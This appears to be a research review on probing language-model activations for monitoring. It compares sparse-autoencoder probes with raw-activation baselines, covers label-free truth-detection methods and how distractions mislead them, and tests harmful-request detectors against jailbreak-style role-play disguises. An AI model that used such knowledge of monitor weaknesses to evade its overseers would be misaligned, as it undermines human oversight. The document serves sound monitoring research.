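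They then ask whether a practitioner who already has the five methods would gain anything from also having SAE probes. They call this test the quiver of arrows. For each task, they select the method with the best validation AUROC, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compare the test AUROC of the two selections:

gain = AUROC_test(best of baselines and SAE probes) − AUROC_test(best of baselines)

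Adding SAE probes to the methods a practitioner chooses from can lower the final test score, even if the practitioner picks the method with the best validation score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on the validation data and 0.88 on the test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.86. The practitioner would choose the SAE probe and score 0.02 lower on the test data than with logistic regression.

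Choosing between methods by test score would have hidden such losses. The higher of two noisy test scores is on average above either one, so adding a second method seems to help even when it is no better than the first. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the paper's two lead researchers, Subhash and Josh, say they made this mistake at first. Their SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, until the researchers found that the validation scores could not reliably identify the better method.

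### Results with plentiful, scarce and faulty data

Kantamneni and colleagues first gave each method 1,024 training examples, or as many as the dataset had. The number of latents in the dictionary hardly affected the SAE probes' scores, but dictionaries with more active latents per token gave better probes. Scores also kept rising with k, the number of latents the probe uses, on almost every task, even though the reason for using a sparse probe was that a few latents might be enough. For the later tests, the team chose k = 16 because those probes are easy to interpret and might overfit less, and k = 128 for performance. They based these choices on test scores, which would tend to favour the SAE probes slightly.

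When SAE probes were among the options, the selection procedure chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test AUROC fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues were not surprised, because logistic regression on raw activations already works well when there is plenty of balanced data. They hoped SAE probes would have an advantage in harder conditions.

A probe with 16 weights should have its clearest advantage over one with thousands when training data is scarce. The experiments tested this with 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. With very few examples, many probes score perfectly on the validation data, and the selection procedure breaks ties in favour of SAE probes. It therefore often chose an SAE probe for the smallest training sets, but average test AUROC didn't improve at any size.

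**Class imbalance.** The share of positive examples varied from 5% to 95% in both the training and test data. The procedure selected SAE probes more often at the extremes, again without an average gain. A monitor may face much rarer positives, such as one harmful request in 10,000, and this test provides little evidence about performance at that rate.

To test the effect of label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels. Because this also corrupted the validation labels, they dropped the selection procedure and compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, which used 128 latents from a dictionary of 16,000. The SAE probe did better on a fair number of tasks but worse on average, and its performance declined as the noise increased.

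Plain logistic regression again did better than the SAE probes on inputs from a different source than the training data. On Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE probes again brought no average improvement with plentiful, scarce, imbalanced or mislabelled data, although a few individual tasks showed gains that had not appeared with Gemma.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe still lost on average. This comparison matters because the selection procedure might be unfair to SAE probes. Adding several of them at once gives more chances for one to score well on the validation data by luck and then do badly on the test data.

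### Better dictionaries

The dictionaries could also be at fault. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, from the original ReLU autoencoder to TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. They used the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and dictionaries of 16,000 latents. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was small compared with the variation between dictionaries. They conclude that better reconstruction at a given sparsity has not led to better probes, so reconstruction error may be a poor guide to a dictionary's usefulness.

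A commenter on their post argued that even a perfect dictionary could do worse than raw activations in this comparison. All the probes read the same layer, which was the best one on average for the baselines. If the model represents a concept clearly at some other layer, a sparse probe has no good latent to use, while a raw-activation probe can combine many weakly related directions. The model might not represent a property such as logical implication as a direction at any layer. A complicated property might also be made up of hundreds of simple features, too many for a probe limited to 128. Someone who replied agreed that using a single layer somewhat favours raw-activation probes but expected the effect to be small, and nobody in the exchange tested this.

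*SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by using artificial activations made from known features. Every feature is present by construction, so a poor result can't be due to the choice of layer. The measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with the catch rate:

F1 = 2 · precision · catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The best autoencoder, a Matryoshka design, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the raw activations reached 0.974, averaged over the 4,096 most frequent features. So the autoencoders did not fully recover the features, even in data built to contain them. But the logistic regression learned from well over a million labelled activations, so the result does not apply when labels are scarce.

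SAE probes can match probes on raw activations, even when they read many latents at once. Barin-Pacela and colleagues report the same average score, 92.21, for probes on TopK autoencoder latents and on raw activations across eight text-classification datasets, with training and test texts drawn from the same sources. Their paper carries a corrigendum. A tie is a weak reason to train an autoencoder, because a probe on raw activations doesn't need one.

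### Pooled latents and Anthropic's bioweapons classifier

An earlier result from Anthropic was encouraging. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. They used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose dictionary had a million latents. They trained both models' dictionaries on text with extra biology so that more latents would cover the subject.

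The classifiers learned from synthetic prompts. On other synthetic prompts, max-pooled latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better. On prompts written by people, the simpler method did better for both models. For the small model, reading the last token worked better than max pooling, and for Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations slightly outperformed latents. Bricken and colleagues were unsure why, but they suggest that max pooling may overfit, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt as the last token does. The results on human-written prompts matter more than the synthetic ones, since a monitor has to work on prompts that people write.

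Classifiers using latents outperformed those using raw activations more clearly when Bricken and colleagues translated one of the synthetic sets into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded it in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. The AUROC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with raw activations. This result comes from one dataset on one subject, and the prompts were still synthetic.

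To recover what the autoencoder loses, they also trained a separate classifier on the residual, h − ĥ, which is the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. They gave its output to the main classifier along with the latents. Where latents had done worse than raw activations, this closed the gap. Surprisingly, the residual alone did about as well as either. One possible reason is that the L1 penalty shrinks the latents, so the residual may contain a weak copy of everything in the dictionary. For example, if a concept has strength 2 in the activation and its latent has strength 1.6, the residual still contains the concept's direction with strength 0.4, and a linear classifier can compensate with a larger weight.

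Latents also made better decision trees, which classify a prompt through a series of yes-or-no questions. One simplified tree used latents for dangerous pathogens, spreading something through the air, and keeping a pathogen alive. A person can check a tree like this at a glance, but the trees were less accurate than logistic regression.

Kantamneni and colleagues offer two explanations for why their results look worse for SAE probes than those of Bricken and colleagues. The first is chance, because Bricken and colleagues studied only one subject, and SAE probes do win on a few datasets. The second is that Bricken and colleagues used a weak raw-activation baseline. They max-pooled the raw activations too, which works poorly, and they suggested that attention-based pooling might help both kinds of classifier.

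Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with baseline probes, with and without pooling, on a random selection of their tasks. When both used only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the comparisons. Max-pooled SAE probes won 19.6% against last-token baselines, but the SAE win rate fell to 8.7% when both sides could choose between last-token and pooled probes and the baselines included attention pooling.

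These percentages are based on very few tasks. The paper reports 60 tasks, but its full results list 46, and the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. The stronger baseline therefore reduced the wins from nine to four. The AUROCs on four of the tasks show how the result varies. The middle column gives the highest test score among six SAE probes, so it somewhat overstates their performance.

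| Task | Raw activations, last token | Best SAE probe | Raw activations, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Is the place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Does the tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Does one sentence neither imply nor contradict another? | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

On the first three tasks, attention pooling without a dictionary scores similarly to or better than the dictionary-based classifier, so the classifier's lead over the last-token baseline doesn't show that the dictionary helps. On the fourth, the last-token baseline scores best, perhaps because the relation between two sentences only becomes clear at the end.

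Gallifant and colleagues (2025) had also reported that SAE probes beat raw activations, on safety-related datasets. They pooled the latents, used all of them instead of the top k, and converted each value to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and 0 otherwise. Their raw-activation baseline used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same conversion, their SAE probes got worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling, because the studies also differ in the latents they select, the classifiers they train and the baselines they use. It concludes more narrowly that a stronger baseline removed much of the SAE probes' apparent advantage within Kantamneni and colleagues' own experiment, which seems right.

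### Latents chosen by their descriptions

If a latent's description is accurate, a monitor could use the latent directly, with no labelled examples. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this on the two-billion and nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of the dictionaries' latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to detect it.

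For each concept, the training set had 72 texts that included it, written by a language model, and 72 texts without it. Each generated text cost less than $0.00006, so the labelled data for one concept cost less than a cent. The test set was harder because it included texts that used a related word in a different sense, so a detector that relied on the word alone would raise false alarms.

One of the supervised methods, difference in means, is even simpler than logistic regression. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the result as the probe's direction:

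w = (average h over positives) − (average h over negatives)

This subtraction also ranks latents in a k-sparse probe, but here it produces the probe itself. Wu and colleagues also tried a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, not activations, and a language model prompted to judge whether the concept was present. They tested latents chosen by description and latents chosen by AUROC on the training examples.

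| Method | Needs labelled examples | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | yes | 0.940 |
| Prompted language model | no | 0.929 |
| One latent, chosen by training AUROC | yes | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | yes | 0.914 |
| One latent, chosen by description | no | 0.695 |

Latents scored much higher when they were chosen using labels instead of their descriptions. With 144 labelled texts, one could find a latent that scored 0.917, so a good detector often existed but had the wrong description, or at least a less suitable one than its neighbour. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, so better descriptions might help. But anyone with the labels to choose a latent can also compute a difference in means, which needs no dictionary and scored higher.

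The supervised scores may be somewhat inflated, because a trained classifier could partly learn to recognise which model wrote a text. One language model wrote the positive texts, while the ordinary negative ones came from the Gemma model under test. Wu and colleagues included the bag of words because it exploits statistical quirks of generated text, and its score of 0.914 suggests that these texts had some. A latent chosen by its description could not be fitted to such quirks. The hard negatives limit the problem but probably don't remove it.

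Wu and colleagues also added 3,600 negative examples per concept, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%. At the earlier layer of the smaller model, F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.68 for the linear probe and from 0.77 to 0.28 for latents chosen by description. The latents' original 0.77 was already weak, since flagging every text in a balanced dataset would give an F1 of 0.67. The ranking of the methods barely changed, and sparsity did not make the latents less prone to false alarms.

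### A test on GPT-4o

The most favourable result for SAE probes comes from Tillman and Mossing's *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (April 2025), which compared probes on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tasks were to detect harassment and violence in passages labelled by experts, to detect wrong answers the model had given to factual questions, and to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

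Their dictionary had about 512,000 latents. OpenAI trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of conversation, none of it specific to the four tasks. The SAE probes max-pooled the latents over each text and kept the 1,000 that differed most between the classes. That is about eight times as many as Kantamneni and colleagues' larger probes used, although the exact number made little difference. For harassment, ten latents were competitive when there was plenty of training data.

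Max-pooled SAE probes outperformed last-token probes on raw activations for harassment, violence and wrong answers, but they did worse on sentiment when there were few training examples. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token already contains most of the information about a review's sentiment, so the other tokens mainly add noise. Consistent with this, SAE probes that used only the last token did better on sentiment than the pooled ones.

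On the other three tasks, pooling seems to account for much of the advantage. Max-pooling the raw activations didn't help, in line with Kantamneni and colleagues' results, but it was crucial for the latents. Sparsity seems to have mattered less, since the probes did about as well when Tillman and Mossing pooled the values before the activation function set most of them to zero. The encoder may therefore help mainly by supplying many directions along which taking a maximum makes sense.

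Tillman and Mossing also tested prompted probing, which takes more computation while the model is in use. The operator adds a question after the text, such as whether it contains violence, and a probe reads the raw activation at the last token of the prompt. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that token. Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples overall, and with plentiful data they were about as good as SAE probes. However, the model has to process the text a second time, which removes much of the computational savings of using a probe. Combining prompted probing with SAE probes brought little further improvement.

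The SAE probes were less convincing on unfamiliar inputs. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and did the same with conversations and other kinds of passage. In two of the four comparisons, SAE probes did worse on the new inputs than last-token raw-activation probes that had scored the same on familiar inputs. Prompted probes did at least as well as last-token probes in all four.

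They recommend SAE probes when labelled data is plentiful, there is budget to train a dictionary, and rerunning the model on every text is undesirable. Even then, fine-tuning a separate classifier may be better. They did not test this systematically, but they mention that a much smaller moderation model, trained on more data, matched or slightly exceeded their best results on harassment and violence.

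They didn't test attention pooling, the baseline that removed five of the nine SAE wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment. Their raw-activation probes used the last token, or a maximum or average over tokens, and none of these methods learns which tokens to read. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from a good dictionary and how much from reading the whole text. The dictionary may well be better than those in the other studies, since GPT-4o is probably much larger than the Gemma and Llama models they used.

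## Finding a direction for truth without any labels

Apart from latents chosen by their descriptions, every probe described so far has needed labelled examples. Labels are a particular problem when the property is truth, because people may not know the right answer, and a probe trained on their labels may learn what they believe instead of what is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses no labels, only the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

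### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts. For example, x⁺ might be "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ "Are cats mammals? No". Nobody has to know which answer is correct. The language model processes both texts, and researchers record the activation at the last token of each.

The two activations differ for two reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference is useful. To remove the first, CCS subtracts a separate average from each group:

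u⁺ = h⁺ − μ⁺ and u⁻ = h⁻ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation of all the "Yes" texts and μ⁻ that of all the "No" texts. Suppose an activation has two entries, one for the final word (5 for "Yes", −5 for "No") and one for truth (1 for true, −1 for false).

| Text | Activation | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Are cats mammals? No | (−5, −1) | (0, −1) |
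| Are cats reptiles? Yes | (5, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Are cats reptiles? No | (−5, 1) | (0, 1) |

Subtracting the average "Yes" activation leaves only truth because "yes" is the right answer to half of the questions. If "yes" were always right, the average would be (5, 1), and subtracting it would remove truth as well. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets to avoid this, but balancing a dataset already requires labels.

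The probe is an ordinary linear one, p(x) = σ(w·u + b), where σ is the sigmoid function. CCS adjusts w and b to minimise the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for every input, so the second term, for confidence, penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero.

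| Pair of answers | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Evasive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Contradictory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| Both rejected | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer a new question, the probe averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and predicts "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". If every answer were reversed, the consistent pair would become 0.1 and 0.9, and its loss would still be 0.01. Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test set and reported the more accurate one. They also suggest a way to choose between the readings without labels. If the probe puts statements A and B on opposite sides, "A and B" must be false, so the side where the probe puts "A and B" is the false side.

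They also tried two simpler methods based on the difference d = u⁺ − u⁻ for each question. One takes the first principal component, the direction along which the differences vary most, and splits the questions by the sign of their scores. The other searches for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. Neither method has a term for consistency or confidence.

Labels can also enter earlier, when researchers write the pairs. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) pairs a correct statement with an incorrect one, and acknowledges that the writer must know which is which. Writing pairs that end in "Yes" and "No" doesn't require this knowledge.

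### Accuracy and transfer between datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six models, including T5 with 11 billion parameters and GPT-J with six billion. Their ten datasets covered areas such as sentiment, news topics, story endings and common sense. The table gives average accuracy over five of the models, leaving out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
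|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, with its answers rebalanced to half and half | 67.2% |
| First principal component | 70.1% |
| Clustering | 70.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

CCS was more accurate than asking the model, but 12.5 percentage points less accurate than a probe trained with labels. Its accuracy depended heavily on the model, ranging from 62% for GPT-J to 82% for UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions.

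In another test, Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd questions and answers before each prompt to mislead the models. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like evidence that the activations still contained the right answer when the output was wrong. However, a list with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unusual. The prefix also lowered CCS's accuracy, from 81.0% to 73.5%, when CCS used activations from the part of UnifiedQA that produces the answer.

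Burns and colleagues tested each CCS probe on all the datasets it wasn't trained on, and in most cases it did about as well as a probe trained on the test dataset itself. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly above the 71.2% average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The researchers took this as evidence that models may have a general representation of truth.

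This test was easier than a monitor's task. Burns and colleagues computed separate averages for each dataset, so the probe received activations already centred for the new source. A monitor that receives one request at a time, from an unknown mix of sources, has no such averages. Burns and colleagues also chose the better of the two readings after seeing the test results. If a probe's direction had reversed on the new dataset and it was right only 20% of the time, the reported accuracy would have been 80%.

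### Other features satisfy the same loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features besides truth would satisfy the consistency rule. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies it perfectly. Let g(q) be 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, depending, for example, on whether the question has an even number of letters. Now define a probe by

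p(x⁺) = g(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − g(q)

The consistency term is [g(q) − (1 − (1 − g(q)))]² = 0. The confidence term is also zero, because either g(q) or 1 − g(q) is zero. The loss is therefore as low as possible, and the probe's prediction for each question is g(q).

Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem for real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1. Starting from any probe, they replace p by 1 − p for both texts of any chosen question. A pair of answers of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency term is 0.01 both times. The confidence term falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because the original formula rewards answers near 0 but not answers near 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by taking the minimum over p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which makes the confidence term 0.01 both times. So for any probe that tracks truth, another probe has the same corrected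 loss but tracks something else.

The theorems don't show that CCS will find such a probe. A linear probe can only use what the activations contain, and they probably have no direction for an even number of letters. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the outcome depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations. That feature might be truth, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

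### Experiments with distracting features

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on two versions of T5 and on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, so the problem occurs in large models too. They ran each method from 50 random starting points.

In the first experiment, the task was to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. The researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. On Chinchilla, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance (50%). The principal component and clustering methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The results of CCS depended on its starting point, and many runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

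A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. This happened with Chinchilla and the standard T5 after one mention of her opinion, but with a T5 trained to follow instructions only after several emphatic repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues warn against concluding that the probe had found Alice's beliefs, since it may only have detected whether the proposed answer matched the word in her opinion.

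In the third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gave examples in which she answered wrongly whenever a text was about a company. It did not state her opinion about the text in question. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs predicted her wrong answers about companies but were still fairly accurate on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answers. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, could not reproduce this result on three other models, so it is weaker evidence than the results of the first two experiments.

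Small changes in wording can affect accuracy even without a deliberate distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Farquhar and colleagues added an instruction to interpret each question literally. This made the label-free methods more accurate on Chinchilla, but the effect was less consistent on the other models. Without labels, a researcher could not have known which wording worked better.

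### Why prominent features win

CCS can detect "Banana" even though both texts of a pair contain the word and the probe has to give them opposite answers. Laurito and colleagues explain this by supposing that models also represent combinations of features. Let y be 1 if the text ends in "positive" and −1 if it ends in "negative", and let b be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". If the activation has a direction for the product y·b, the value along it is b on the positive text and −b on the negative one. Over the whole dataset, these values average to zero, so the normalisation doesn't remove them. The difference between the two texts is 2b, which depends only on the added word.

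Laurito and colleagues define a prominent feature as a direction along which the differences vary a lot. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the positions of the two normalised activations along a direction, then

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

where E is the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which allows a probe to be confident. The last is large when the two positions have opposite signs, as consistency requires. So CCS and the principal component method favour much the same directions.

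Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by removing one term of the CCS loss at a time. They used Llama 2 with seven billion parameters and five datasets on which CCS works well. Accuracy was 87% to 100% with the full loss, 81% to 100% with only the confidence term, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency term. The consistency term encodes the logical rule that motivated CCS, so the rule contributes little by itself. Many directions satisfy it trivially, because the activations hardly vary along them and the probe gives every answer a probability close to 0.5.

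Which feature is most prominent depends on the dataset. Suppose truth has a strength of 1 in the activations and agreement with Alice has a strength of 3. If Alice is right half the time, the differences between paired texts are ±2 for truth and ±6 for agreement with Alice, with independent signs. The variances are 4 and 36, so the first principal component is agreement with Alice. In a dataset without Alice, the first component would be truth. Someone who repeats the search on new data may therefore get a direction for a different concept without any warning.

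Keeping the old direction can also fail. Suppose Alice was always right in the original dataset. Every difference was either (2, 6) or (−2, −6), so the first principal component points along (1, 3). If Alice rejects a true answer in a new text, the activation is (1, −3), and its score is 1·1 + 3·(−3) = −8. The probe classifies this true answer as false, even though the probe was perfectly accurate on the original dataset.

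Schouten and Bloem found an example without adding a distraction. They used COPA, a standard dataset where the task is to choose which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. CCS had 55% accuracy in a typical run, and the most prominent contrasting direction tracked sentiment. The two options often differed in how pleasant they were. For example, one option might be that guests went hungry and the other that they were gracious. The second most prominent direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy.

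### Attempts to find the right feature

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distraction before searching. They average the two activations of each pair, group similar averages into clusters, and normalise each cluster separately. If the clusters separate "Banana" from "Shed", b is constant within each cluster. The product y·b then has one value on all the positive texts and the opposite value on all the negative ones, so subtracting each set's average removes it. In the random-word experiment on Mistral 7B, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to 77% and of the principal component from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression with labels reached 94%. They say their method doesn't solve the problem of distinguishing a model's knowledge from beliefs it simulates for a character.

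Schouten and Bloem look for every direction along which paired activations tend to have opposite signs. They choose directions v of length 1 that make

Σ (v·u⁺)(v·u⁻)

as negative as possible, where the sum runs over all pairs. An exact solution exists, so the result doesn't depend on a random start. That is a real improvement, because CCS accuracy on one dataset of logical implications ranged from 49% to 90% between starts. The solution also ranks the directions by how strongly they contrast. If several have similar strengths, as on COPA, the pairs probably differ in more than one way. This is a useful warning sign, but a single dominant direction could still represent something other than truth.

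Burns has suggested that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each set of beliefs could be consistent, so adding more rules of logic might not single out the model's own knowledge.

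Some newer methods change the comparison instead. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares the answer options within a multiple-choice question. Its main version uses questions that the model answers correctly, and subtracts the average activation of the wrong options from that of the correct one. A label-free version subtracts each question's average activation, then takes the first principal component. The paper argues that comparing options for the same question addresses the prominence objection. This comparison does remove anything that all the options share, but the COPA options also belonged to the same question and still differed in sentiment.

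In *Unsupervised Features Mining via Activation Geometry*, LeVi, David and Fomin (2026) name the feature they want in an instruction, such as "Is this prompt malicious?" They put the instruction before each text and subtract the activation without it from the activation with it. They report that the resulting features predict the model's own judgements, and that a single direction fits some of them better than others. Naming the feature seems more promising than hoping it will be the most prominent one, but it only works if the model responds to the instruction.

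### Tests on harder data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether naming the desired feature in the prompt is enough for a method to find it. They used Llama 3.1 8B and political statements from the LIAR dataset. Some prompts asked whether a statement was left-wing, and others whether it was factually correct. When the prompts asked about correctness, almost every method still gave answers that matched political leaning better than correctness, including CCS, the principal component, direct prompting, and a probe trained with labels on easy number comparisons. The only exceptions were combinations of many principal components.

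They also added a distraction to school-level maths problems by stating which answer a professor favoured, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Unusual punctuation lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two, which suggests that only fairly prominent distractions reduce accuracy much. Normalising the clusters separately barely helped against the professor's opinion. This may be because the professor's answer was a different number in each problem, so the activations did not form two neat groups as they did with "Banana" and "Shed".

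A related method, which searches for labels instead of a direction, has the same limitation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) looks for a set of labels in which the language model can predict each label from the others. The researchers tested it on pairs of poems, counting the one containing the word "sun" as better without telling the model. As they expected, the method did no better than guessing, because containing that word is not part of the usual idea of a good poem.

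Most of the traffic that monitors check is harmless, which creates another problem for training. Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of computer commands, of which either 99% or all were safe, and tested how well each method ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. No method that learned from these sequences had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons instead of these sequences reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Imbalance did not always hurt performance. On the maths problems, CCS and the principal component did at least as well when all the training solutions were wrong as when half were, but clearly worse when all were right. Canavan and colleagues found the result with all-wrong solutions surprising, because normalisation should have removed truth both when all the solutions were wrong and when all were right.

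The scores gave little indication that a question had no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. A result of 50% would mean that the scores were equally spread out for both, while a result near 100% would mean that the political scores clustered around a neutral point. Every label-free method was below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. A monitor built this way could therefore give confident scores to questions that have no factual answer.

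These failures are hard to notice because label-free methods are most useful where nobody has reliable labels to check them against. Canavan and colleagues warn that good results on standard datasets may therefore be misleading. An operator who has labels for the intended traffic can use them to detect the failures, but could also use them to train an ordinary probe.

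## Accuracy when the test inputs differ from the training data

A probe trained with labels can also fail on new inputs, because its labels cover only texts already collected. Smith and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to help with this problem, even if they made no difference on familiar inputs, because a concept such as violence should still be recognisable when the subject or wording changes. Four studies from 2025 tested versions of this idea and reached different conclusions.

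### Harmful requests from new sources

Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the nine-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. A request counted as harmful if the user wanted help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They first removed formatting differences between the two, some of which they had noticed by inspecting latents.

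They then disguised some of the requests. To harmful requests, they added text meant to make the model comply, such as a role-play. They made other requests harmless but kept the alarming text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. A probe that relied on alarming words alone would misclassify these harmless requests.

The test on new inputs changed both the sources of the requests and the disguises used to make the model comply. It used a different set of harmful requests, a set of requests that sound toxic and that models often refuse by mistake, and some of Google DeepMind's own chat data. Four disguises appeared in training, and two others appeared only in the test. The harmless instructions were also different. Where disguises varied in strength, Smith and colleagues trained on the weaker ones to make the test harder. They used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 from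 the same sources for validation, and 3,850 for the test on new inputs.

A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the new data. Single latents did much worse and couldn't even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit the training data and were nearly perfect on validation examples from the same sources, but did noticeably worse on the new data. It made little difference whether the researchers chose the latents by the gap between class averages or with an L1 penalty.

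They had predicted the opposite. But the raw-activation probe scored 0.999, so a probe on the latents could not have done noticeably better. A harder test would have been fairer in that respect, though even a tie would have been encouraging.

Limiting the probe to a few latents was only part of the problem. Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the full reconstruction ĥ, which combines all the active latents, and found that they did worse than probes on the original activation h.

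| Dictionary | Loss on training data | Loss on held-out data from the same sources | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these losses are in AUROC, the original dictionary lowers the score on new data from about 0.999 to 0.95. The probe then ranks the harmless input above the harmful one in about one in 20 pairs, instead of about one in 1,000.

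A simple model shows how the same missing information can matter so much more on new data. Suppose activations have a strong direction for an alarming tone and a weak one for harmful intent, and the dictionary keeps only the tone. If a share m of harmful requests sound innocent, and the same share of harmless requests sound alarming, a probe that reads only the tone has an AUROC of

1 − m

With m at 0.2% in the original sources and 5% in the new ones, the probe loses 0.002 on familiar inputs and 0.05 on new ones, which is similar to the measured losses. A raw-activation probe could avoid the loss by learning the intent direction from the few training examples where tone and intent disagree. The real cause may be different; for example, the dictionary may reconstruct unfamiliar activations less accurately.

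The original dictionaries' training data may also have been a weakness. Google DeepMind had trained them on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user messages, not real conversations. Smith and colleagues therefore used conversations to train new dictionaries from scratch and to continue training the old ones. Both approaches helped about equally. Continued training, which takes less compute, closed about half the gap to the raw-activation probe.

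Smith and colleagues also tried resetting some latents before the extra training and adding the probe's training prompts to the dictionary's corpus, but neither made a clear difference. A lack of relevant text in the corpus therefore probably doesn't explain the remaining gap, although they warn that their experiment may have been too noisy to detect small improvements.

### Possible reasons for the gap

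Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case a probe on a few latents couldn't capture it even with a perfect dictionary. The category may also be fuzzy and depend on the labellers' values, but then it is surprising that the linear probe transferred so well.

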